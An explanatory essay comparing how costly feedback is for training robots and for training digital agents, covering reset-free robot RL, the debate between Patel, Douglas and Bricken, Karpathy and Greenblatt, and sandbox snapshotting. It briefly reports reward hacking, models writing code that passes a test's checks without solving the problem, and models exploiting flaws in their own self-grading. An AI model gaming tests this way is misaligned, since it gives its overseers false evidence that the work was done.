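# Digital Agent Tasks and Robotics: How the Cost of Feedback Differs

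## What feedback costs, and what a robot pays for it

In machine learning, feedback is information about how well a system did a task that developers can use to improve the system. A program that writes software gets feedback when its code is run against tests. A robot arm that plugs in a cable gets feedback when a person or a camera checks whether the plug went in. Systems that learn by trial and error need a lot of feedback, and the cost of each piece depends heavily on the kind of work.

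The cost of feedback is a common reason for expecting digital agents to improve much faster than robots. A digital agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running programs or filling in forms on websites. Its surroundings are data, so a developer can often save them, restore them and run many copies side by side. A robot works on physical objects, which a developer can't copy this way, and someone or something has to put them back after each try. Some people respond that long digital tasks still involve waiting for people, outside services and results that nobody can check yet.

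### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The part of the system that chooses actions is its *policy*, now usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs actions. An *attempt* is one run at a task from a starting state to an end, which papers call a rollout, an episode or a trajectory. The *environment* is everything the system acts on during an attempt, such as a table and the objects on it for a robot, or a computer with its files, programs and services for a digital agent.

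Each training cycle begins with the environment in a state from which the task is possible. The policy acts until it finishes, fails or runs out of time. A *grader*, which many papers call a verifier, then scores the attempt. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. A training program uses the score to adjust the policy's parameters. A *reset* returns the environment to a starting state so that the next attempt can begin.

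The training program searches for the policy π that maximises the expected return J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly minimal reward. A person watches the robot and marks the end of each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0), and every earlier step scores 0. The hard part of the tasks lasts 5 to 20 seconds, at 50 motor commands a second, so training has to work out which of several hundred commands helped from a single success or failure mark. This is one reason why RL needs many attempts.

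Feedback speed can be measured by *throughput*, the number of attempts that finish per hour, and by *latency*, the time one attempt takes from start to score. Ten robots have ten times the throughput of one robot but the same latency.

### A simple account of the cost

The two lines below are plain bookkeeping for comparing cases, not a formula from the literature.

> **Cost per scored attempt** = running time + reset + human attention + expected damage + grading
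>
> **Calendar time** = number of successive rounds of learning × (attempt + grading + update)

The items in the first line have different units (machine seconds, people's minutes, worn gears), so adding them up requires deciding what a minute of attention is worth. Expected damage is the chance of breaking something times the cost of fixing it.

The second line counts only the steps that must happen in sequence. A round is a batch of attempts with one version of the policy, followed by an update. If one robot makes fifty attempts per round, "attempt" covers all fifty and the resets between them. With fifty robots, it covers only the longest single attempt and its reset. Extra robots shorten each round, but the rounds must still run one after another because each needs the policy the previous one produced. Some systems overlap the terms, such as that of Xu and colleagues, which runs the learning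 while the robot is moving so that much of the update time adds nothing to the total.

Developers can also train a robot in a simulator, where resets take no effort, but the policy may do worse on the real robot. The figures that follow come from training on real hardware.

### One robot's ledger

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, object that methods for choosing what a robot should practise measure the budget in attempts. These methods count an 18-second attempt the same as a 48-second one, and an attempt that ends with a person stepping in the same as one that does not. To measure the difference, they built a six-motor arm from 3D-printed parts and hobby-grade servos, and gave it two tasks that undo each other. *Place* moves a cube from a taped square to a tray, and *retrieve* brings it back. They trained a separate policy for each task on human demonstrations (43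 for place, initially 51 for retrieve). A camera-based detector grades the attempts. It needed three corrections before they could rely on it, since a cube in mid-air, for example, can look like a cube in the tray.

For each attempt, the software records three costs: the time t, the summed joint travel d (a stand-in for motor wear) and the number of human interventions h. Telrandhe and Sharma propose a scheduler that would choose attempts to maximise the sum of G − λ·c, where G is the gain in competence from an attempt and c is the triple (t, d, h). The weights λ set how heavily the operator counts each second of robot time, degree of joint travel and human intervention. If all the weights are zero, the scheduler considers only the gain in competence.

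In the pilot session the arm made 11 attempts in ten minutes and needed a person once. Six attempts succeeded, in 18 to 40 seconds each. The failures took 242 of the 434 seconds of execution time, or 56%, because a failing attempt can run until the cap of about 48 seconds. At the end of the session the arm hovered a centimetre or two above the cube, failed, and then did the same thing again. The scheduler would have let it repeat this indefinitely.

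Telrandhe and Sharma then compared two rules over 51 minutes of robot time. Under the feasibility rule, the robot attempts whichever task the cube's position allows. Under the retry-limit rule, it does the same but calls a person after two failures in a row.

| | Feasibility rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions and robot time | 3 sessions, 30.9 min | 2 sessions, 20.1 min |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
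| Execution time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The retry limit looks worse on every measure, but five sessions are too few to show that it is worse. The gap in success rates has p = 0.21 and the gap in time lost to failures has p = 0.40, so chance could easily have produced either. Most of the extra human time also had little to do with the rule. Of the 10.4 seconds per success, 7.1 went to cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, including one repair of 130 seconds, and only 0.8 went to stops that the retry limit alone had caused. Failures also did not come in streaks, so a rule against repeated failure had little to prevent. Place attempts right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as place attempts in general (28 of 47).

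The overhead looks steadier, at about a quarter of robot time under both rules (26% and 27%). It consists of moving the arm back to its home pose and waiting for the detector. The arm needs that move because every demonstration began from the home pose, and without it the place policy failed all five times inside the loop.

Under the feasibility rule, simple division gives about 29 seconds of running per attempt, about 10 seconds of homing and detection, and just under 2 seconds of a person's time. The robot makes roughly 90 attempts per hour, not counting the time when someone is helping.

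All of this comes from a small preprint on one low-cost arm and one cube. The policies stayed frozen throughout, so the arm did not learn from its practice, and Telrandhe and Sharma have tested their cost-aware rule only by replaying the logs. Other hardware would change the number of seconds in each category, but probably not the categories themselves.

### Getting people out of the reset

The arm took up so little human time because its two tasks reset each other. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had argued earlier, in *Leave no Trace*, that the bottleneck for many real-world tasks was the time when data collection stopped while the system waited for a person to reset the scene, not slow collection itself.

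Their remedy was to train two policies at once, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that undoes it. Training the reset policy also produces a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates how well a reset would go after action a in state s. If a successful reset scores 1 and a failed one 0, Q is the probability that the reset succeeds. The software checks Q before each forward action. If Q is below a threshold, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. Eysenbach and colleagues add that the number of failures allowed should depend on the cost of a manual reset, a point Telrandhe and Sharma later built a ledger around.

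On a simulated pushing task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. With a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many as ordinary training. The method still needed some manual resets in both cases. These resets take no human effort in simulation.

Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, trained a real four-fingered hand mounted on an arm. A hand learning to turn an object in its palm often drops it, and a single policy that recovers from every kind of drop is very hard to learn. So the researchers split recovery into smaller tasks: pushing the object back to the centre of the table, picking it up, and flipping it into the palm. A *task graph* maps the current state of the scene to the task the hand should practise next. If a pick-up fails, the hand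 goes back to recentring the object, and each recovery is itself useful practice.

The hand trained this way for over 60 hours without interruption. But people had first done a lot of work to draw up the task graph, give each task its own reward function, and design a hand that could run for more than 100 hours without breaking.

By 2026 a general-purpose model could take over some of the supervision. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave a robot arm eight tabletop tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene, and the software favours those with the poorest recent record. After the attempt, the model compares images from before and after and returns a pass or a fail. Its verdicts on 100 test pairs of images all agreed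 with human labels and took 2.6 seconds each on average. Grading has therefore become a small part of the work when a camera can see the outcome.

Across five runs, the average success rate on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. Fang and colleagues report that one representative run fitted 456 attempts into six hours. Nobody labelled rewards, but a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, mostly because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so a person could leave the room only briefly. The approach also depends on tasks that undo each other. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not extend to tasks whose end state offers no useful next step. Many physical tasks are like this, such as gluing two parts together.

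### Fewer attempts, still expensive ones

The larger change in recent years is that robots can start from models already trained on web images and text. Developers train these models further to output robot movements, and the results are called vision-language-action (VLA) models. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) report that one widely used model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of data from people steering robots by hand. A newer model, GR00T N1.7, was trained on 20,000 hours of human video. A policy that can already do most of a task needs practice only on the part it gets wrong, and Kadam and Parsa say RL on deployed robots has recently become practical at scale.

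Xu and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, use RL to improve a robot with little practice. They leave the large model unchanged and compress its internal state into a short vector, which they call the "RL token". Two small networks, a critic and an actor, then train on that vector. The critic estimates the value Q of a short sequence of movements. The actor proposes such sequences and is trained to minimise −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖², where x is the token together with readings of the robot's own position, a is the actor's proposal, and ã is what the large model would have done. The second term, weighted by β, penalises departures from the large model's movements, which already partly work, so the actor adjusts those movements instead of searching from scratch. RL also covers only the few critical seconds of each task, such as when a plug meets its socket.

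After 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, success on a difficult screw-installation task rose from 20% to 65%, and the critical phase of the easier plugging tasks ran about three times as fast. Each result used 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets, other overhead, or the 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations that came first for each task. A person also had to label every attempt and decide when to hand control to the small network. On the Ethernet-plugging task, the method was ahead after five minutes of data from the critical phase, which took about 40 minutes of experiment to collect.

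*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between recorded time and real time. The robot learns in rounds of 50 or 100 attempts. An operator places the objects, watches, and takes over when the policy goes wrong. After each round the team retrains the policy, and many of the next round's attempts start from the positions where it had failed. In the one session the team timed, 200 attempts at routing a cable through clips took about 5.2 hours and yielded 104 minutes of recorded motion. Each attempt took about 94 seconds of session time for 31 seconds of motion, a ratio of three to one.

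Ankile and colleagues also compiled the robot time that other groups report for their training systems, including SERL, HiL-SERL (which adds human corrections) and RL-100. They warn that each group defines robot time differently, so the table below is not a ranking.

| System and task | Attempts | Stated time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, cable routing | not stated | 31 min | includes resets and computation |
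| HiL-SERL, cable clipping | not stated | 1.25 h | includes scripted motion, stops and computation |
| Xu and colleagues, four precision tasks | 400–1,000 per task | 15 min–5 h per task | leaves out resets, overhead and demonstrations |
| Ankile and colleagues, cable routing | 600, with demonstrations | 4.1 h | recorded motion only; leaves out resets and evaluation |
| Fang and colleagues, eight tasks together | 456 | 6 h | total interaction time of one run |
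| RL-100, orange juicing | 1,890, with demonstrations | 31.5 h | data collection, with demonstrations |

For comparison, Ankile and colleagues note that QT-Opt, a grasping system from 2018, needed months of robot time across a fleet. QT-Opt learned a broader skill than any in the table, so the drop from months to hours overstates the progress. It still seems clear that the robot time needed is falling.

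The skills that robots learn with the least training work only in a narrow range of conditions. In HiL-SERL's cable task, the object's starting position varies by 4 centimetres and its angle by 10 degrees. Ankile and colleagues tested the effect of a wider range in a simulated task, fitting a square nut over a peg. The learning algorithm behind HiL-SERL succeeded 84% of the time when the nut started within a small area and the peg stood still, but 0% when both could start almost anywhere on the table. With human corrections, success rose to 94% on the easy version and only 2% on the hard one. On the real cable task, with starting positions spread over tens of centimetres, Ankile and colleagues' own best policy seated both clips in 17 of 50 trials after 600 attempts.

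So the saving has come mainly from needing fewer attempts. A single attempt still took about 39 seconds of robot time on the hobby arm, 47 seconds in the run that Fang and colleagues describe, and 94 seconds in the timed cable session, with a person on call in each case. The low counts also depend on a pretrained model that people spent thousands of hours steering robots to create, though one such model can serve many tasks.

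## Three views on whether digital tasks escape the problem

Everyone in this debate agrees that a language model, which is a neural network trained on text, can easily practise short programming exercises, because it doesn't need to reset a robot or keep a person on call. They disagree about longer digital work, such as preparing a company's taxes. Some AI researchers expect this to be easy to practise too, while others expect delays much like those in robotics. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, sorts tasks by how easily a system can practise them, whether they are digital or physical.

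### Cheap practice

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, made the optimistic case in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. LLM stands for large language model, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

RL on language models had recently begun to work, most clearly in mathematics and competitive programming, and Douglas attributed this to feedback. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run code against tests, which gives a much cleaner score than human ratings do, since people are biased by things like the length of an answer. Douglas said that automatic scores are flawed too, because models sometimes write code that satisfies a test's specific checks without solving the problem. He still thought that how well models do depends on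 how good their feedback is.

Language models also have a head start in RL, which can only reinforce success if some attempts succeed. Douglas recalled that learning curves in papers from around 2017 stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basics of its environment. A language model already has enough knowledge to succeed at some tasks early on, so it starts learning almost at once.

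Douglas then extended the argument to *computer use*, the operation of ordinary software through its screens, buttons and forms. He saw no fundamental difference from programming, because a model can take in a screen much as it takes in text. He considered computer use only "slightly harder to pose into these feedback loops" than maths and coding. He thought it had progressed more slowly because AI companies had put more effort into coding. Coding was worth more to them, and their researchers cared most about the kinds of problem by which they judged their own intelligence.

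Bricken's version of the argument is economic. He said that even if AI research stopped making progress, we should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because data on them is valuable enough and easy enough to collect. This would hold even if developers had to teach a model every task separately. Douglas agreed that existing methods would be enough with the right data, and that the expense would be trivial compared with workers' salaries. The argument therefore holds even if feedback costs money, as long as teaching a model a task costs less than paying people to do it.

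Patel asked whether longer tasks would slow this down, since a model has to wait longer for a score. Bricken was partly sympathetic, but said that people break work up and practise the difficult parts, and he expected models to do the same once they had the basics. Douglas conceded that the subject can limit the pace, since progress in biology, unlike maths, depends on how fast cells grow. For many tasks, though, he expected developers to run enough attempts in parallel. He also thought that long tasks can be easier to score than short ones because they end in a clear result, such as whether a website works and people like it. The hard part is getting a model to reach such a result at all. Developers can pay people to write lessons and grade the steps along the way, or pay for computing and let the model keep trying.

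Douglas blamed the slow progress of robots on missing data rather than the cost of attempts. Programmers have put a vast amount of code on the internet, and nothing similar exists for human movement. He said that if developers had motion recordings from a reasonable share of the population, robotics would be on course to be solved about as fast as software engineering. He has also predicted that robotics will start working much faster than people expect, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The two explanations are connected, because a robot that starts with better training needs fewer attempts.

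Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised another possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. A model might do most of its learning in games, code and simulated settings, where data is easy to collect, and then need only a little experience of messier work. If this transfer worked well enough, the expense of practising the real task would hardly matter. As an illustration, Cotra imagined 10 million practice runs on video games cutting the real-world data needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million examples to 10,000. If each example took an hour of real work to collect, that would cut the collection time from about 5,000 working years to five.

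Cotra thought AI companies seemed to be trying this and could succeed, but she did not claim they would. She said she would prefer a world in which AI needs a lot of data for each job, because the harms would then appear in smaller forms first, and people would have many chances to respond.

### The case for delay

Patel (2025) replied to Douglas and Bricken in June, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He says he isn't an AI researcher, but he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build tools with language models for his podcast. According to Patel, the two forecast that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to do their taxes, and it would search their email, ask people for invoices and file the return. They were more careful in the interview. Douglas was confident that models would handle receipts for expense reports by then, but he said that full tax returns would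 depend on whether somebody at an AI company cared enough to train for them.

Patel gives three reasons for expecting slower progress in computer use:

1. Longer tasks need longer attempts. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job right. Computer use also involves images and video, which take more computing than text.
2. Little prior data exists. Language models learned from a huge stock of text, and there is no comparable record of people using software.
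3. Ideas that look simple take a long time to get working. By Patel's count, two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, although the basic idea was to train a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers.

The length of an attempt matters because rounds of learning run one after another, and running more copies side by side doesn't change that. If a model needs, say, 100 rounds, the attempts alone take a little over eight hours at five minutes each, and more than eight days at two hours each. If each attempt includes a week of waiting for suppliers to answer emails, they take almost two years. Longer attempts also make each score less informative. An agent that gets a single score for a whole tax return has the same difficulty as Xu and colleagues' robot, on a larger scale.

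Patel illustrates the lack of data with a comparison from the start-up Mechanize: even with the necessary computing power, all the text available in 1980 would not have been nearly enough to train GPT-4. He concedes that a model may already have learned a lot from text about how software interfaces work, and that models might write millions of interfaces to practise on. But he had seen no public evidence that models needed less data than before, and he suspects that such schemes are harder than they sound. He gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing invoices.

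His larger complaint is that models don't learn on the job. His human editors got better by noticing small things in their own work and thinking about what the audience liked. A model can pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He therefore thinks that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and that more data alone wouldn't make much difference.

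In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel turned this complaint into a dilemma. By then an industry was building practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains many small tasks like this one, which vary from person to person and from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved.

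This objection concerns the cost of building the environment and the grader before the first attempt. If that cost is F and people use the resulting skill N times, the cost per use is F/N. N is enormous for operating a web browser, but it may be too small to justify the cost for recognising macrophages on one lab's slides, even if every attempt is free. Bricken and Douglas's comparison with salaries is therefore much more convincing for common tasks than for rare ones. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models on browsers and other common tools in advance, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

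He applies the same reasoning to robots. People need very little training to steer existing robots remotely and do useful work with them, so he concludes that the hardware is mostly good enough and that robots lack an algorithm that learns as people do. Without one, developers have to go into a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry. On this account, robots and digital agents have the same weakness. Attempts are easier to run in the digital case, which makes the weakness easier to work around but doesn't remove it.

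The dilemma seems overstated, though. Patel expects *continual learning*, his term for learning that continues during use, to arrive gradually. He thought AI companies would probably release a first version in 2026, and that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In the meantime, practice environments would still be worth building, and AI could still take over a lot of work. Douglas was more optimistic. Transformer reports that he predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

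Narayanan thinks the world outside the model limits how fast AI can develop. An agent that books travel, for example, will meet unusual cases that nobody planned for. He believes agents can learn to handle these, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers then have to wait for the cases to come up, and people may not want an unfinished system to practise on them.

Narayanan treats the cost of errors, the digital counterpart of a robot's expected damage, as separate from the difficulty of collecting data. An agent that researches a question and writes a report produces only text, and a reader can discard a bad report, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake has spent someone's money. He thinks this difference explains much of why agents work well on some tasks and not others.

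Some goals also depend on what other people do. Narayanan's example is running a successful company, which means having an edge over competitors. If every company can use the same AI, it gives none of them an edge. This suggests a limit to rehearsal, because an agent that practices in an environment that rewards last year's winning strategy may learn the wrong thing.

Narayanan said that good generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against the speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. The experiment most likely to change his mind would be to develop, entirely or mostly in a lab, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint by talking to the client. He would also be impressed by a reliable shopping agent that was too slow and expensive to sell, since he doesn't expect cost barriers to last. He and Cotra largely agree on which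 evidence would settle the matter but disagree about what it will show.

### Karpathy's three conditions

Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), compares AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, he writes, the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether someone could write down exact rules for them, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, developers state a goal and training searches for a program that meets it. The best predictor is now whether a system can practise the task and have the result checked. For that, the environment has to meet three conditions:

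- It is resettable, so the system can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient, so the system can make a lot of attempts.
- It is rewardable, so an automated process can score any particular attempt.

Karpathy uses these conditions to explain why AI progress has been uneven. AI has improved rapidly at maths, code and puzzles with correct answers. It has improved more slowly at creative work, strategic work and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense, although people do many of these on a computer. For these tasks, developers have to hope that skills carry over from other training, or settle for training models to imitate human examples.

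One of Karpathy's own projects meets all three conditions. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, an interview from March 2026, he describes leaving an AI agent overnight to improve the training of a small language model. He had already tuned the training, drawing on two decades of experience. The agent had an objective, a metric and limits on what it could change. By morning it had found several improvements, including a setting that he had forgotten to apply to one part of the model. The agent can undo any change to the code, a small model trains quickly enough for many attempts, and the metric scores each attempt.

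Other tasks give less obvious results. Take Patel's tax example and the cube that Telrandhe and Sharma's arm carries back and forth.

| Condition | A small firm's taxes | Moving the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Resettable | In part. A developer can restore the files, but nobody can unsend an email or easily undo a filed return. | Mostly. Each of the arm's two tasks undoes the other, but a person has to fetch a cube that lands out of reach. |
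| Efficient | No, if suppliers have to answer. Patel allows a competent manager a week. | Fairly. One arm makes roughly 90 attempts an hour. |
| Rewardable | In part. Software can check the sums, but the owner may have to say whether a hotel stay was for business. | Yes. A camera-based detector grades the result. |

By this test, the physical task is easier to practise. It is also far simpler and less valuable, and a second robot arm costs much more than a second copy of a set of files. But whether a task is digital clearly doesn't by itself determine how easy it is to practise.

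A developer could also improve the tax column by building a practice version of the task. It would use invented companies with invented receipts, so the right answers would be known. Software could play the suppliers, and nobody would file the returns. That version could meet all three conditions, so whether the same work meets them depends on how someone sets it up for practice. Cotra and Narayanan were discussing whether a model trained on invented companies could then handle a real one.

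According to a summary of the *No Priors* episode, Karpathy still expects digital work to change first, then the sensors and other devices that connect computers to the physical world, and then physical manipulation, which he thinks will lag significantly. His conditions may explain this order, since digital work is usually easier to reset and to repeat many times. Digital tasks differ from one another most in how easily a program can score them.

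Karpathy was using nearly the same test in April 2026, with "repeatable" in place of "efficient", according to an AI-written summary of a talk that MarketNews reposted. Dubach reports two qualifications in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Karpathy thinks that AI can eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated. He also thinks that a model's abilities depend on what AI companies choose to put into its training, which is close to Douglas's point about priorities. This second qualification makes the conditions harder to test, because a task may lag only since no company has tried to train for it.

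### Greenblatt's reply to Patel

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of Patel's June essay. He too doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But in a reply among the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, he rejected the claim that RL can't resemble the way people learn on the job.

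Greenblatt's best guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. An AI could do RL on both kinds of feedback. Greenblatt thinks it would currently learn less well than a person because it is worse at *self-verification* and has lower *sample efficiency*. Self-verification is the ability to judge one's own work correctly, even when training rewards the model for exploiting any flaw in that judgement. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each attempt. He calls these "more like quantitative than qualitative issues" and says that AI systems are improving at both.

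He also suspects that simple methods would fix Patel's examples. Some further training on Patel's transcripts, with a bit of RL, would probably teach a model his preferences, and an AI could run that training itself. Nobody had yet turned this into an easy product feature. For harder tasks, he expects developers to work around poor sample efficiency by building many practice environments, using a lot of compute where feedback is scarce, and training on much more data than any person sees. This extra training is easier to justify because a model can learn a skill once and then run in many copies. That last argument is harder to apply to Patel's macrophage example, since few copies would ever need that skill.

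Greenblatt supports this with a rough estimate. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If AI learned as efficiently as the best people while using about as much computing as a brain, runs of that size would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman systems. He therefore expects AI to fully automate AI research while still learning less efficiently than the best people, so in his view poor sample efficiency need not prevent very high performance.

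The reply is most convincing for tasks that a system can easily attempt many times. A system that needs a thousand times as many attempts as a person can still learn quickly if each attempt takes a minute and many run at once. If each attempt takes a week and involves a real customer, needing that many could rule out learning by practice. Patel and Greenblatt could therefore each be right about different tasks.

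### Questions that separate the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions about how digital tasks work in practice:

- Can a system resume a task midway? Bricken's idea of rehearsing only the hard parts depends on getting back to them cheaply. If the system has to start from the beginning each time, Patel's two-hour wait applies to every attempt.
- Does running attempts in parallel shorten learning? Douglas expects it to for many tasks, but the gain depends on how many rounds have to follow one another.
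- Is failure harmless? It should be in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment where an agent's actions are meant to have no outside effect. Narayanan is concerned with work that an agent can't learn fully in such a place.
- Can developers imitate outside systems and people? Invented suppliers help only if the skills that a model learns with them carry over to real ones.
- Who can score new work? Karpathy's conditions require an automated score, and Greenblatt hopes that models will learn to judge their own results. For some work, such as a company's strategy, even experts may not know for years whether an attempt was any good.

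## Saving and restoring the state of a task

Rehearsing only the hard parts of a long task, as Bricken suggested, requires an easy way to return to them. On a computer, developers can often take a *snapshot*, a stored copy of the computer's state, and restore it later. They can also *fork* a snapshot, which means starting several independent continuations from it.

### What a snapshot has to contain

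Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. It edits three files, installs a library, starts a database and runs the tests. Later commands depend on all of this, as Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a description of the system on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs its agents' practice computers. If a snapshot leaves out the library or the database, the next command may fail through no fault of the agent. A complete snapshot contains:

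- the files on the whole disk, including installed packages and anything the agent built along the way
- the contents of memory
- the running programs, with the files they have open
- the agent's own record of the attempt, meaning its instructions, its reasoning, the commands it gave and the results it saw

Many tools save less than this. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that agent software often relies on git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, which can't capture every change to the disk. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps snapshots of individual files, but Wang and Zheng report that these miss changes made by shell commands, such as a newly installed package.

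The files, the running program and the agent's record also have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens otherwise. If only the files are restored, the running program still has file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. If only the program is restored, it works on files that have changed since. The agent's record can cause the same problem: if it shows that the agent installed a library, the agent will try to use that library whether or not the restored disk has it.

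*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the disk and the record together, and only at the end of each of the agent's turns. In the middle of a turn, the agent has already decided on all the turn's commands, and it has no record from which it could continue after running only some of them.

Losing the record can also distort training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's language models, describes software that saves every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, so that the model can continue from the same place after a more urgent job takes over the chips. Starting the answer again would take more computation and bias the results. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the unfinished ones would push the model towards writing short answers.

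### Why a snapshot can be cheap

Copying a computer's whole disk and memory after every step would be slow, but a single step changes little of either. Dong and colleagues measured this while a search program looked for ways to fix bugs in well-known Python projects. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the agent's memory and about 0.005% of its files.

*Copy-on-write* storage can save a task's state without copying every file. When the system takes a snapshot, it makes everything saved so far read-only and puts an empty layer on top. If a program then changes a file, the system copies that file into the top layer and changes the copy. To read a file, it looks in the top layer first and works down through the older ones. Deleting a file leaves a marker that hides the older version. To restore the snapshot, the system discards the layers above it and adds a new empty one. To fork it, the system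 gives each continuation its own top layer over the same saved layers.

The work needed to save a task's state therefore depends on how much data changes, rather than on the total amount. Wang and Zheng's file system creates a new branch in under 350 microseconds, regardless of the original's size, and copies a whole file the first time an agent edits that file. Dong and colleagues' system copies only the 4-kilobyte blocks that change, so an agent can edit one line of a large file without causing the whole file to be copied.

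Memory can work the same way. Dong and colleagues' system makes a duplicate of the agent's running process and freezes it. The two share memory until one of them writes to it. To go back, the system discards the current process and makes a new one from the frozen duplicate. It also writes the memory to disk in the background, in case it has to delete the duplicate to save space. Restoring from the disk copy takes 9.29 milliseconds.

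The table gives average times from tests on the bug-fixing searches. E2B and CubeSandbox are sandbox systems that save a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then run the earlier commands again | 313 ms, once per task | 14,221 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
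| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Saving the state with DeltaBox also doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the language model to choose its next action. When Dong and colleagues reran whole searches, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1–2% with DeltaBox.

Part of this speed comes from saving less. DeltaBox leaves the virtual machine running and restores only the agent's process and the project's files. The snapshots leave out the operating system kernel, the network connections and any files outside the project, which all the branches share. The speed matters most for this kind of search, which saved its state about 26 times and restored an earlier one about 28 times per task. For an agent that works for an hour before going back once, the half-second that E2B needs would make little difference.

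Snapshots also take up space. Without a limit, the frozen duplicates increased memory use 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. Dong and colleagues therefore delete snapshots that the search can no longer reach. They can also skip snapshots after commands that only read files, which made up 77% of the steps in one of their tests.

### Running the commands again

Without a snapshot, an agent can return to an earlier point by starting over and repeating the commands that led there. This method, called *replay*, is the slowest in the table. It took 14 seconds, about half of which was spent repeating the commands and most of the rest restarting the agent and reloading its data. Replay takes more time as the task gets longer. An agent that uses replay to visit each of 100 successive states has to take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps.

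Replaying steps is also slower than restoring a saved state for agents that use screens and buttons. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in practice environments for such agents. On a simulated phone, restoring took 2.97 seconds and replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds. In a set of simulated computer applications, the times were 3.21 and 11.3 seconds.

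Replay may not even restore the same state. A command that installs the latest version of a library may install a different version the next day. Chai and colleagues warn that the screen can differ too, because a click may arrive before a page has loaded or while an animation is still running. Even harmless differences make it hard to tell whether a replay has worked. Liu and colleagues checked 248 attempts for points that matched a state they had already saved. They found identical files in 91 cases but an identical record in only 2, and they attributed the gap to details such as timestamps, process numbers and the names of temporary folders.

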